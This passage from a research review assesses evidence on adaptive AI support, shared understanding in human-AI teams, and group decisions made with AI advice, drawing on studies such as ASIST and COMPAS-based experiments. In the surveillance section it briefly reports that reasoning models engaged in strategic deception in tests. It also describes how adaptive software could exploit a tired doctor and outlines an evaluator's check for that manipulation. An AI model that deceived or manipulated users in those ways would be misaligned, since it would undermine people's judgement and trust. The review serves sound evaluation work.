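Vogl sets out the steps between sensing a person's state and helping them, each of which needs separate evidence. A reliable signal does not establish what state the person is in, knowing the state does not establish that performance will suffer, and predicting that it will suffer does not establish that stepping in will help. The evaluation should therefore first measure how accurately the system infers the person's state, with results reported separately for each kind of user. It should then compare decisions made with the adaptive system and decisions made with the best fixed system, which gives everyone the same support. Without that comparison, evaluators cannot tell whether a benefit comes from the model of the person or from the support itself.

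The quiz trial compared three ways of timing the same help. Its 32 participants got 62% of the questions right when the system adjusted its timing to them, 55% when it adjusted at random and 51% when it did the opposite of what its rules required. People also accepted more help under the adapted timing, about ten times in twenty questions, compared with six or seven otherwise. The paper's headline gain of 21 points comes from a comparison with a warm-up round, in which people scored 41%. No group could get help with every question, so the trial doesn't show that sensing works better than a help button that is always on the screen.

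The quiz system also received immediate feedback, which few critical decisions offer. After each question, this feedback showed whether the person had answered correctly, and the system stepped in sooner if they had been wrong without help. A system in a hospital or a headquarters would often have to wait days for that information and might never receive it.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveCoPilot*, measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain while eight pilots worked through a nine-step preflight checklist in a virtual Black Hawk helicopter. A classifier labelled their mental load as too low, too high or optimal, and a language model chose between text, speech and a translucent virtual hand that pointed to the next control. According to the classifier, the pilots' working memory was at its optimal load more often with this guidance. But they made about 55% more errors than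 with the plain checklist, and about as many as with guidance chosen at random. The shorter completion times mentioned in the abstract were not statistically significant. With only eight pilots, these results are tentative, but they show why a system's estimate of someone's mental state cannot replace measuring how well they do the task.

The results were more encouraging in a simulated command centre. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) had 25 students, most with military training, use drones to protect a convoy. If an eye tracker showed that they had not looked at an important change within three seconds, a message or flashing box appeared. Participants did better with these cues overall, but the improvement was significant only among those who had first done a run without them.

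Practice may explain this pattern. People who started without cues had both cues and experience in their second run. Those who started with cues had experience but no cues in their second run, so the benefit of practice may have offset the loss of the cues. Or the cues may help only people who already know the task. The study compared the cues only with no cues at all, so cues that appeared for everyone might have worked as well without an eye tracker, although they would have cluttered the screen.

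The strongest evidence for adaptive support comes from *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), which used no sensors. The researchers recorded 142 people making decisions about exercise prescriptions with different kinds of AI support, such as an explanation without a recommendation, or advice on request. They then used reinforcement learning, a method that learns from rewards, to work out which kind to offer in which situation, taking into account the AI's uncertainty and people's need for cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys mental effort. In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, those who received support chosen for accuracy did significantly better than those who received any other type, and achieved synergy.

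This comes much closer to the comparison an evaluator needs. But the system adapted to the case as well as to the person, so part of the gain may come from withholding advice when the AI was unsure, which requires no model of the person. Support chosen to help people learn was less successful. It taught people more than support chosen for accuracy did in only one of the experiments, and only among people with a low need for cognition.

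### Surveillance, manipulation and errors for unusual users

Shafti and Lim acknowledge that an AI system must observe people more closely to understand them more deeply, and that this raises privacy concerns. Replacing a pulse sensor with a log of every click doesn't remove these concerns, because an employer could use the log to rank or discipline staff. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) warn that clarifying questions can also draw out sensitive information. An employer can reduce the risk by collecting only data that measurably improves decisions, keeping it from managers, and deleting it after each shift.

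A system could use the same information to steer people. Software that detects when a doctor is tired could show fewer options to reduce the strain, or could choose that moment to push a recommendation the doctor would normally question. Ackerman found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, readily engaged in strategic deception during tests of their ability to model others. To check for manipulation, an evaluator can compare relative self-reliance with the adaptation on and off. If people give up correct answers for wrong advice more often when the system adapts to them, the system has become more persuasive without becoming more helpful.

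Errors for unusual users are easy to miss in an average. If a classifier is right 90% of the time for 95 staff and 40% of the time for the other five, its overall accuracy is still 87.5%. Someone with a tremor may move the mouse erratically even when calm, and some heart drugs keep the pulse low under stress. Liu and colleagues calibrated their system to each person with twenty practice questions, which helps if the person's normal pattern is stable. The trials suggest that these systems would leave some people out. Jei and colleagues could not calibrate the eye tracker for two of their 25 participants and did not recruit anyone who was colour-blind, and Wen and colleagues had to discard some brain recordings from two of their eight pilots.

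### The EU's restriction on emotion recognition at work

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or heartbeat. The reasons given in the Act's preamble include doubts about whether such systems work and the unequal power between employers and workers.

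The preamble does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, and mentions systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban, the exceptions are narrow and do not cover general monitoring of stress at work. The Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes.

A hospital could therefore use a system that detects when a surgeon is falling asleep, but a system that tracked doctors' stress all day to adjust its tone would probably be illegal. The control-room assistant that infers stress from an engineer's voice and pulse would need a specific safety justification. The ban does not apply to the version that infers the engineer's goal from the options they open and reject, because it uses no biometric data and does not infer emotion. Data protection law still governs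 what the power company may do with the log.

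## Shared understanding in teams

An assistant can infer one engineer's goal correctly and still support the control-room team poorly if a colleague is working towards a different goal. When several people and a machine work together, an evaluator also has to check whether they understand the task in compatible ways. Researchers study this under the names shared mental models, situation awareness and common ground.

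### One patient, three kinds of understanding

Suppose a motorcyclist arrives at an emergency room, probably bleeding internally. A doctor leads the team, an anaesthetist manages the airway, and a nurse gives blood and drugs. An AI system monitors the vital signs and suggests next steps.

The team's shared mental models are the compatible ideas its members bring to the job. Ideas about the task cover goals, procedures and equipment, such as the rule that the airway comes first. Ideas about the team cover each member's role and abilities, for example that the nurse fetches the blood and that the AI has no record of drugs the ambulance crew gave. Members had most of these ideas before the patient arrived.

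Situation awareness concerns this patient at this moment. The nurse sees that the blood pressure has dropped to 85, takes this as a sign of bleeding, and expects the patient to need blood within minutes. A team has good situation awareness when each member knows what they need to know to carry out their own responsibilities. This definition is from the psychologist Mica Endsley, quoted in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024).

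Common ground is what people know and know that they share. If the doctor and the nurse both notice the drop but neither mentions it, the nurse can't tell whether the doctor is waiting on purpose or hasn't looked at the monitor. When the nurse reads the number aloud and the doctor repeats it, the number becomes common ground. Linguists call this checking "grounding".

A team can have one of these without the others. For example, its members may know the procedure perfectly but miss the drop because a sensor has slipped off.

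Team members need the same knowledge only where one person's work depends on another's. Elsewhere, it is enough to know whom to ask. The nurse has to know that the doctor wants to move the patient in five minutes, because that affects which drip to start, but doesn't need to know what the doctor hopes to see on the scan. The three people also have to divide their attention, because if they all watched the monitor, nobody would be watching the patient.

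Humr and colleagues argue that autonomous systems cannot share situation awareness with people, partly because these systems cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise and have no equivalent of pain or pleasure to signal that something matters. The argument is conceptual and is not tested in an experiment. An evaluator can test whether the machine's representation of the patient is compatible with the team's understanding without settling this question.

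### Comparing how people connect ideas

One way to measure shared mental models is to ask each member how closely pairs of concepts are related, and then compare the answers. In this invented example, the doctor and the nurse rate six pairs from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (closely related):

| Pair of concepts | Doctor | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Falling blood pressure and internal bleeding | 7 | 6 |
| Falling blood pressure and blocked airway | 2 | 3 |
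| Falling blood pressure and scan | 5 | 4 |
| Internal bleeding and scan | 6 | 7 |
| Blocked airway and scan | 3 | 2 |
| Internal bleeding and blocked airway | 1 | 2 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.89, so the doctor and nurse organise the task in much the same way. A researcher can also turn the ratings into maps by drawing a link wherever someone gave 5 or more. The doctor's map then has three links, and the nurse's has two of the same three. Dividing the number of shared links by the number that appear on either map gives a similarity of 67%.

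Both numbers measure agreement, but people can agree on a mistake. Researchers can check for this by also comparing each person's ratings with an expert's. A high score isn't always desirable either, since a specialist should connect some ideas that a colleague does not.

When a team includes a machine, the method requires the machine to rate the pairs, which a simple alarm cannot do. It also assumes that the ratings reflect whatever guides the machine's actions. A language model would probably rate the pairs much as a doctor would, because it learned from text that doctors wrote, but it might still recommend a scan for a patient who is too unstable to move.

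People's feeling that they think as a team is distinct from the similarity of their mental models. *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition* found that how artificial a teammate seemed affected how well participants believed the team thought together, but had no significant effect on the similarity of mental models. A questionnaire about team spirit would therefore have shown a change that the comparison of mental models did not.

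### Stopping the simulation to ask questions

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests what people know in the middle of a task. The researcher freezes a simulation at a moment nobody can predict and blanks the screens. Everyone answers a few questions from memory, and the simulation resumes. In the emergency room, the questions might be:

- What is the patient's systolic blood pressure, to within 10 points? (perceiving)
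- What is the most likely cause of the change in the last two minutes? (understanding)
- If nobody acts, what will the patient need first in the next five minutes? (projecting)

The right answers come from the simulator's record, or from an expert panel for the second and third questions. If the true pressure is 85, an answer of 90 counts as right and 110 as wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers, which researchers usually report separately for each question.

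For a team, the researcher selects the questions that matter to more than one member. Suppose the doctor and the nurse both need the answers to four questions. They both get two right, give the same wrong answer to the third, and differ on the fourth. They agree on 75% of the questions but are both right on only 50%. The second figure is the useful one, because the five officers who trusted the same outdated map would score 100% on agreement.

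When SAGAT blanks the screen, people can no longer see the data, but software still has the blood pressure in memory. A program may store that reading without representing that the patient is about to get worse. A language model can answer when asked whether this will happen, but it might never have made the prediction unprompted. Using SAGAT on a machine therefore assumes that the machine acts on the same information it can report when questioned.

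Researchers also look for continuous signals, partly because the freezes interrupt the work. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a 2026 review, concludes that combinations of physiological, behavioural and system data predict situation awareness better than any single signal. The review's examples, which include partly automated driving, use these signals to estimate what the operator is aware of, so they don't assess the machine's side of the shared understanding.

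### Listening to the team

Some researchers believe a team's thinking happens in its communication as well as in each member's knowledge. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* describes this view and suggests studying what people say to each other while they work, which doesn't require pausing the task or using questionnaires.

In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of team conversations from ASIST, a DARPA programme that studied AI advisers for human teams. The teams played a version of the video game Minecraft in which a medic, an engineer and a transporter rescue victims from a collapsed building. Each of the 111 teams played two 17-minute missions. A program sorted the words in the transcripts into twelve topics, measured how much of each conversation fell under each topic, and put similar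 conversations into eight groups. The groups' average mission scores ranged from 421 to 635 points.

Given the first tenth of a conversation, the program predicted the whole conversation's group correctly 47% of the time, compared with 16% for always guessing the largest group. This is promising for an assistant that has to decide early whether a team needs help, but the program predicted the type of conversation, not the score. Part of the link between conversation type and score probably reflects practice, since 86% of the missions in the strongest group were a team's second attempt.

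Analysing a team's talk assumes that what people say shows what they understand. But a silent team may be confused, or its members may know each other so well that they don't need to speak. Understanding is even harder to judge from talk when the team includes an AI. A language model can acknowledge every message fluently without using its content, and an AI that takes its data directly from the monitors may coordinate well without saying anything.

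### Inferring a mismatch from what people do

In *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021) tried to detect misunderstandings between team members from their actions. In one of their two scenarios, a junior anaesthetist gives protamine, a drug that restores normal clotting, near the end of heart surgery. The drug must be given over five to ten minutes, because a single large dose can cause a life-threatening reaction. The surgeon expects gradual doses, but the junior may wrongly believe that one dose is correct, and a sterile drape keeps the surgeon from seeing the mistake.

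For each team member, the method uses the same Bayesian calculation as for the grid engineer's goal, but over possible mental models instead of possible goals. It picks the most likely model for each person and reports a mismatch if the models differ.

The researchers tested this on 300 simulated operations, with no human participants. The junior had the wrong idea in 155 of them, and the program detected 119 of these cases (77%) when the surgeon asked for the drug, before any harm occurred. Its overall accuracy was 66%, which implies about 65 false alarms in the 145 operations where nothing was wrong. A program that always raised the alarm would have caught every mismatch, with an accuracy of 52%.

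Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less critical when lives are at stake, but how much they matter depends on how common the mistake is. If one junior in 100 had the wrong idea, the same program would catch about eight mistakes in 1,000 operations and raise about 440 false alarms, and surgeons would soon ignore its warnings.

The early warning also depended on an assumption built into the simulation by the researchers that juniors who misunderstand the task communicate less. In a real operating room, a junior may be quiet because they are competent. In the other scenario, a nurse fetches a tool from outside the sterile area and may have misheard which one was needed. The program detected 76% of these misunderstandings five steps after the request and 98.5% once the task was over, when it was too late to prevent them.

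The follow-up involved people. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, paired each of 60 participants with a simulated robot, and gave half of the pairs an AI coach. In one task, the person and the robot had to carry three boxes to a truck. Each box needed both of them, neither could see the whole area, and they couldn't talk. The coach could see everything. It paused the task and recommended a plan when this condition held:

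expected score if both follow the best plan − expected score with their present plans > cost of the pause + a safety margin

In the box task, each intervention took one time step and the margin was five, so the coach intervened only when the predicted saving was more than six steps. Pairs with the coach scored an average of 90.8 after deductions for pauses, compared with 78.6 for pairs without it. In a flood-rescue task, pairs with the coach saved an average of 6.1 of seven victims, compared with 5.3 for pairs without it.

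This is good evidence that the coach helped, but weaker evidence that it helped by improving shared understanding, because the coach had a complete view of the scene and told people what to do next. Advice from someone with perfect information would also improve the score of a person working alone. A third group, whose coach announced the mismatch without recommending a plan, would have separated the two effects.

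Inferring team members' beliefs from their actions requires a model of how each member behaves under each possible belief. This was easy for the robot because the researchers had set its decision rules. Few hospitals could get such a model of a commercial AI system, and it would go out of date with the next software update.

### A benchmark for common ground

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) adapts a classic puzzle from research on human conversation. A Helper sees a pattern of four tiles and types instructions to a Worker, who must rebuild it from a set of 24 tiles, many of them similar. The same tiles return in new arrangements over four puzzles, so a pair can save effort by agreeing on short names such as "the spiral". In half of the pairs, the Helper could see the Worker's board, which gave the Helper what coactive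 design calls observability.

Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and half of them took each role. The benchmark records whether the final pattern is exactly right and how many words the pair used. It also tracks which expressions each side uses for the tiles and whether these become shorter and shared. To measure grounding, a second language model labels every message as presenting something, asking for clarification, repairing a misunderstanding or accepting what the other said.

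Pairs rebuilt significantly more patterns correctly when the Helper could see the board. That matches research on pairs of people, but many of the other results did not. Accuracy didn't improve over the four puzzles. People who can't see a partner's work normally compensate by talking more, but pairs whose Helper couldn't see the board used about as many words as the others. They also clarified and repaired misunderstandings less, even though they had more need to check their understanding.

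The conversations suggest why. When one participant asked whether a placement was right, the AI replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next tile. Another participant told the AI to rotate a tile by 90 degrees, and had to repeat the correction when that tile came up in the next puzzle. The AI kept repeating long descriptions after people had switched to short ones. People did most of the adapting, and some even adopted the identification numbers the AI's software used for the tiles.

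Poelitz and colleagues tested one model, which newer ones have overtaken, with ten people in each combination of role and view. They did not test pairs of people on the same typed version, so some of the differences from older studies may come from typing instead of speaking. The larger gap for an evaluator is that they did not test whether the pairs that clarified more solved more puzzles. The shared view was associated with more repair and more success, but it could have increased success directly by making mistakes visible.

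### Why shared files are not a shared basis for action

Lindley and colleagues studied teams that work with AI agents for months, rather than the minutes a puzzle takes, and so have to maintain a shared understanding over time. They use the term "coordination continuity" for the extent to which collaborators keep a workable basis for acting together as the work changes. Their evidence comes from interviews and observation in a scientific team, interviews and a workshop with a machine-learning research team, and their own use of a shared repository from March to October 2026.

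Members of the scientific team once gave three different answers to an agent's question. People in the team settled such differences by gathering around one screen and talking. They recorded the agreement in a file that agents could read, but not much of the reasoning behind it. When one specialist handed the work to another, the files showed what an agent had done but often not why.

The machine-learning team rebuilt its shared understanding at regular meetings. Between meetings, members believed they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different ideas of what counted as success. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

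In Lindley and colleagues' own repository, agents consulted the team's written goals first. These goals often stayed the same while the team's thinking changed in meetings. The repository also held transcripts of 186 meetings, too many for anyone to be sure which parts an agent had taken into account.

Before people act on a team's plan, they need to know whether it still stands, who disagrees with it, and what would justify dropping it. A file recording that the team chose the plan usually omits this information. Lindley and colleagues want systems to show the current status of a goal or plan as well as its content. They also want systems to prompt a check at "consequential moments", when someone is about to rely on a record that may be outdated and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. A shift change in a control room would be one example.

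Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is untested. The scientific study followed four people, the other team study followed seven, and the third case is the researchers' own. None of them measured whether continuity improved results, and all three concern office and research work with no emergencies. The narrower claim that giving agents more files is not enough has some independent support. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which files of background information made agents more expensive to run and did not generally help them complete tasks.

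### Teams with AI in simulated missions

Unlike those cases, simulated missions give every team a score. ASIST ran for four years and produced data from 1,160 games, according to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024). In its third study, of 111 teams, most teams had one of six AI advisers, which watched the game and sent text messages. The others had a human adviser or none.

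Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) report in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* that even teams with a human adviser did not do significantly better than teams without one. Their own AI adviser had no knowledge of rescuing victims and based its advice only on teamwork, such as whether players were answering one another's requests. The 13 teams that worked with it had the lowest mission scores in the study but the highest score for collective effort. An evaluator who measured only teamwork quality might have picked this adviser as the best.

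The comparison was not quite fair, because the teams with this adviser had generally scored lower on game skills before they started. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues also argue that the teams were unequal, since 16 of the 28 missions without an adviser fell into the three strongest conversation groups, compared with nine of 28 with this adviser. But those conversations took place during the missions, so the adviser could have caused the difference by disrupting them. The skill tests are better evidence that the teams differed at the start.

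The content of the advisers' messages seems to have mattered, according to an analysis by Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*. Teams scored higher when a larger share of the messages they received passed on useful information, such as the location of a victim (a correlation of 0.32), and lower when a larger share was encouragement (−0.24). These correlations explain only about 10% and 6% of the variation in scores. Encouragement made up 30% of all messages, and during one 15-minute mission an adviser told its team 38 times to keep going and do its best teamwork. Poor performance may also have prompted encouragement, rather than resulted from it.

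AI advisers may benefit weaker teams in ways that average results don't show. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* reports that AI advisers strongly improved the results of teams whose members' profiles suggested low potential.

In the synthetic-teammate studies described in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), teams of three fly a simulated drone and photograph targets in 40-minute missions. The navigator, photographer and pilot each hold information that the others need (*How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*), and in some teams software replaces the pilot. Researchers can introduce an unexpected obstacle and record whether the team notices it, tells the right member and gets past it. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review, reports that teams with a synthetic member score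 significantly lower on this measure of coordinated awareness. It attributes the gap to the software's failure to anticipate what teammates need, especially when something unexpected happens.

In other experiments, mixed teams did better on some measures. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) compared teams of three with zero, one, two or three AI members in a simulation of emergency management. All-human teams had lower scores and lower situation awareness than mixed teams, and all-AI teams did best. In Venturi's *Teaming Up with Artificial Agents in Non-routine Analytical Tasks*, teams of three people solved all the tasks in a real escape room more often than teams of two people and an artificial agent, but they were slower and made more errors.

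Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. A presentation from the National Academies, citing *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), cautions that the advantage of mixed teams depends heavily on how complex the task is. Software that is better at a game will raise a team's score whether or not anyone understands it. The ranking in the emergency simulation fits that explanation, since the highest-scoring teams had no human members who could share an understanding with the software.

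### Does shared understanding predict performance?

The evidence that shared understanding helps all-human teams is fairly strong. Lindley and colleagues cite work linking what team members know in common to how well they coordinate and perform, going back to a 2000 experiment by Mathieu and colleagues and including a 2010 meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus. The link has appeared repeatedly in many kinds of team, though these correlations leave some doubt about the cause, because good teams may develop shared ideas because they succeed.

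No comparable evidence exists for teams that include an AI. In the most direct test, the emergency simulation, participants' ratings of how well their team thought together did not predict its performance. These ratings were only opinions about sharing, however, and comparing mental models or asking SAGAT questions might have predicted more. The drone studies used a better measure and found lower awareness in teams with a synthetic member, but this difference between two kinds of team doesn't show that teams with an AI perform better when they share more understanding. The box-carrying experiment comes closest to showing that shared understanding improves performance, but the coach's superior view explains the result equally well.

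The experiments also differ in what the AI does. Teams could ignore an ASIST adviser without consequence, but nobody could photograph a target if the synthetic pilot flew the wrong way. Hughes and Habli's warning about applying results from one type of team to another applies here. Shared understanding probably matters more for the pilot than for the adviser.

A better test would keep the AI's skill constant and vary only how much understanding the team and the AI share. Researchers could measure each team's shared understanding, including the machine's recorded plan, and then introduce a change that only some members can see. If sharing matters, teams that scored higher beforehand should notice the mismatch sooner and lose fewer points. Until someone runs such an experiment with enough teams, a high score for shared understanding gives reason to expect fewer clashes between people, but using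 it to predict how the team will perform with its machine is only a guess.

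## Group decisions made with AI advice

People who understand a task in compatible ways can still disagree about the answer. A jury, a tumour board or a military staff has to turn several opinions into one decision, and an AI's advice now often reaches all the members at once. The members' separate errors may cancel out, or the advice may lead everyone to the same wrong answer.

### When errors cancel

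Suppose three people judge yes-or-no cases. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If all three copy an AI that is also right 70% of the time, the group is right in 70% of cases, so the vote adds nothing. Partial copying loses part of the gain from voting. If each person copies the AI in a random half of the cases and judges alone in the rest, the majority is right 74.2% of the time. Testing the members one by one would not reveal this loss, because each is still right 70% of the time.

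Copying also makes agreement less informative. Three independent judges are unanimous in 37% of cases, and right in 93% of those. Three people who copy the AI are unanimous every time and right 70% of the time, so their unanimity should reassure a commander much less.

But copying the AI helps a group when the AI is more accurate than the group's pooled judgement. Being more accurate than each member isn't enough. For example, if the AI is right 85% of the time, three people who copy it do better than three who vote independently, provided the majority vote is right less often than that.

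### Groups and individuals with the same AI

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of individuals and groups. The researchers asked 93 individuals and 92 groups of two or three to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used. The groups discussed each case in a chat room and had to agree before moving on.

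| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong (overreliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was right (underreliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Confidence after correctly rejecting wrong advice (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 4.09 |

All of these differences except the one in accuracy were statistically significant. The groups followed the AI more often, but they were no better at telling when to follow it. They gave its answer in 76% of the cases it got right and 68% of those it got wrong, a gap of 8 percentage points, compared with 10 for individuals. COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants in the pool, so following it more often could hardly have raised accuracy.

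Voting alone would not produce so much overreliance. If three people each side with wrong advice 53% of the time, independently, their majority does so 54% of the time, well short of the groups' 68%. The rest may have come from how groups used the advice. In the chat logs, some groups opened by stating whether they agreed with the machine, and others used it to settle arguments. One member wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". The rule that groups had to agree probably encouraged this. But participants saw the advice from the start, so the study cannot show how many of them changed their minds because of it.

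The groups did better on fairness. Individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while for groups the gap was about 2 points.

Afterwards, participants learned the outcomes and divided the credit or blame on a pie chart. For correct decisions, people who had worked alone claimed about 55% of the credit, while group members claimed about a third and gave the rest to their teammates and the AI. Group members claimed less partly because they had more parties to share the credit with. Even after allowing for that, they gave the AI significantly more credit than individuals did. They did not give it significantly more blame for wrong decisions, so there is no sign that groups used the AI as a scapegoat.

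A newer experiment points the other way. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 19 logic puzzles to students working alone or in teams of four. Everyone first answered privately, then saw chatbot-style advice that was right on 13 of the 19 puzzles. Individuals finished with 69% right, compared with 79% for teams that saw the advice before their discussion and 75% for teams that talked first. Teams were also less likely than individuals to give up a right answer because of wrong advice.

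The paper's figures appear to contradict its conclusion that discussion with peers improves performance more than AI does. In the teams that talked first, discussion cut errors from 38 to 32, and a second discussion with the AI's advice cut them to 19. The study had only six teams by the paper's count, or seven judging by its error totals, so chance could explain the differences in accuracy.

The two experiments probably conflict largely because their tasks differed. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, even if the AI disagrees, but nobody can prove that a defendant won't reoffend, so accepting the AI's prediction becomes a convenient way to end the argument. The private first answers may have helped too, because they gave each student a position to defend. A commander's choice of route is more like the reoffending task than the puzzles, and staff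 with no clear test of who is right may be just as tempted to let the AI decide.

### Pooling judgements without discussion

A group can avoid the pressures of discussion by combining its members' answers with a formula. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) did this with 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had given for 2,133 written cases. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, listed their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases. The physicians never saw the models' answers, so the AI could not influence their diagnoses.

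The researchers first matched different names for the same disease, using a standard medical vocabulary. Each diagnosis then scored 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for how accurate that source had been on other cases. Suppose two physicians and a model have equal weights, and their lists begin like this:

| | First place (1 point) | Second place (1/2 point) |
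|---|---|---|
| Physician A | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism |
| Physician B | Asthma | Pulmonary embolism |
| Model | Bronchitis | Pulmonary embolism |

Pulmonary embolism wins with 1.5 points, although nobody put it first.

The five models combined outperformed 85% of the physicians on the cases each physician had solved, but adding physicians to the models still improved the results. For physicians, adding one of the two best models helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little.

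Mixed groups gain accuracy because physicians and models make different kinds of errors. When the models failed, physicians often had the right diagnosis. A second model trained on similar text is more likely to repeat the first one's mistake, which a vote cannot correct. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the gain is greatest for open-ended questions with many possible answers. This makes sense because wrong answers to such questions tend to differ while right ones match, whereas on a yes-or-no question the wrong answers match too.

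This is strong evidence that people and AI can achieve synergy when a formula combines their answers, but weaker evidence about today's clinics. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and physicians may add less to better ones. The cases were summaries rather than actual patients. Two of the researchers co-founded the platform that supplied the data and have a financial interest in it. The method also does not specify who makes the final decision. If a physician chooses from the pooled list, that physician is again one person weighing advice and may choose badly.

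Showing one person several opinions differs from pooling them. In *More Isn't Always Better*, people who predicted incomes were right 73.7% of the time with advice from three AIs and 70.6% with advice from one, but they were not significantly more accurate with advice from five than with advice from one. When people predicted reoffending, the number of AIs made no significant difference to their accuracy.

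### What an AI can do in a discussion

An AI that advises a group can give it an answer, as COMPAS did, or a fact that the group lacks. When the AI provides a fact, the timing can matter. In *It Depends on the Timing* (2023), an experiment on product development, a chatbot gave teams information critical to their decision. Teams that received it in the first half of their discussion made better decisions than teams that received it in the second half, perhaps because the earlier recipients had not yet settled on a favourite option.

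A devil's advocate argues against whatever the group is about to accept. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of a language model in this role with 120 groups, who were again predicting reoffending. The model challenged either the AI's prediction or the majority's view, and it either asked questions only at the start or also replied to what members wrote. Only the version that challenged the AI's prediction and replied to members raised accuracy significantly, by 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no task.

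The evidence for even this version is thin. The result only just reached significance (p = 0.047), and the researchers tested four versions on several outcomes. This version also did not significantly reduce how often groups followed wrong advice, which is the main reason to want a devil's advocate. These groups were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest, so a manager relying on a satisfaction survey might have dropped this version. They also rated their teammates' information as less precise and less useful than members of unassisted groups did.

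A summariser keeps track of what people have said, which matters when each member knows something the others don't. Psychologists study this with a "hidden profile", a task in which the best option becomes clear only when members combine their private facts. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave groups of five such a task, choosing a city for a sporting event. In some groups, GPT-4o kept a tally of pros and cons and prompted quiet members. These groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, but their rate of choosing the best city was not significantly different (23%, compared with 31% without help).

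A summariser can present information to a group without changing how the group weighs it. If the groups with GPT-4o had decided by counting the pros and cons they raised, 63% of them would have chosen the best city. But every member's own information had favoured the same inferior city, and facts about that city were much more strongly linked to the final choice than facts about the best one.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from 138 groups of three who had to choose the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members or played devil's advocate, depending on what the conversation seemed to need. It was not told which candidate was best. With GPT-5, 56.5% of groups chose the best candidate, whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member, compared with 32.6% of groups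 without it.

The task was easier in one respect, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to confront the disagreement. The scoring may also have overstated the AI's benefit, because a group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, and they sent almost 60% more messages agreeing on a choice. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the third member in groups where two already favoured the best candidate. When the AI wrote to members privately, groups did not reveal significantly more private facts about the best candidate, which fits this explanation. Scoring majority votes as well would help to test it. The experiment also can't show how much the summaries contributed, because the same AI did all three jobs.

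In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The researchers gave the juniors reasons to prefer a bolder option than the seniors did, and the seniors decided whether the junior would receive a bonus. In half of the groups, the junior could privately send objections to an AI mediator, which reworded them and posted them as its own.

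This was meant to protect the juniors, but their rating of how safe it felt to speak up fell from 4.25 out of 7 without the AI to 3.17 with it. Some watched the seniors dismiss their argument because it seemed to come from a machine. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. When the AI instead posted only counterarguments of its own, the juniors were more satisfied and felt no less safe. Only twelve juniors tried each version. The task had no right answer, so the study measured the juniors' experience and not the quality of the decisions.

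### How trust spreads and who challenges the AI

Group members tell each other what they think of an AI. In the chat logs from the 2023 experiment, one person argued against a prediction because the AI had been wrong about many of the practice cases, while another wrote, "I trust the model bot a lot". Such remarks can spread useful knowledge about the AI or just a feeling about it, depending on what they are based on.

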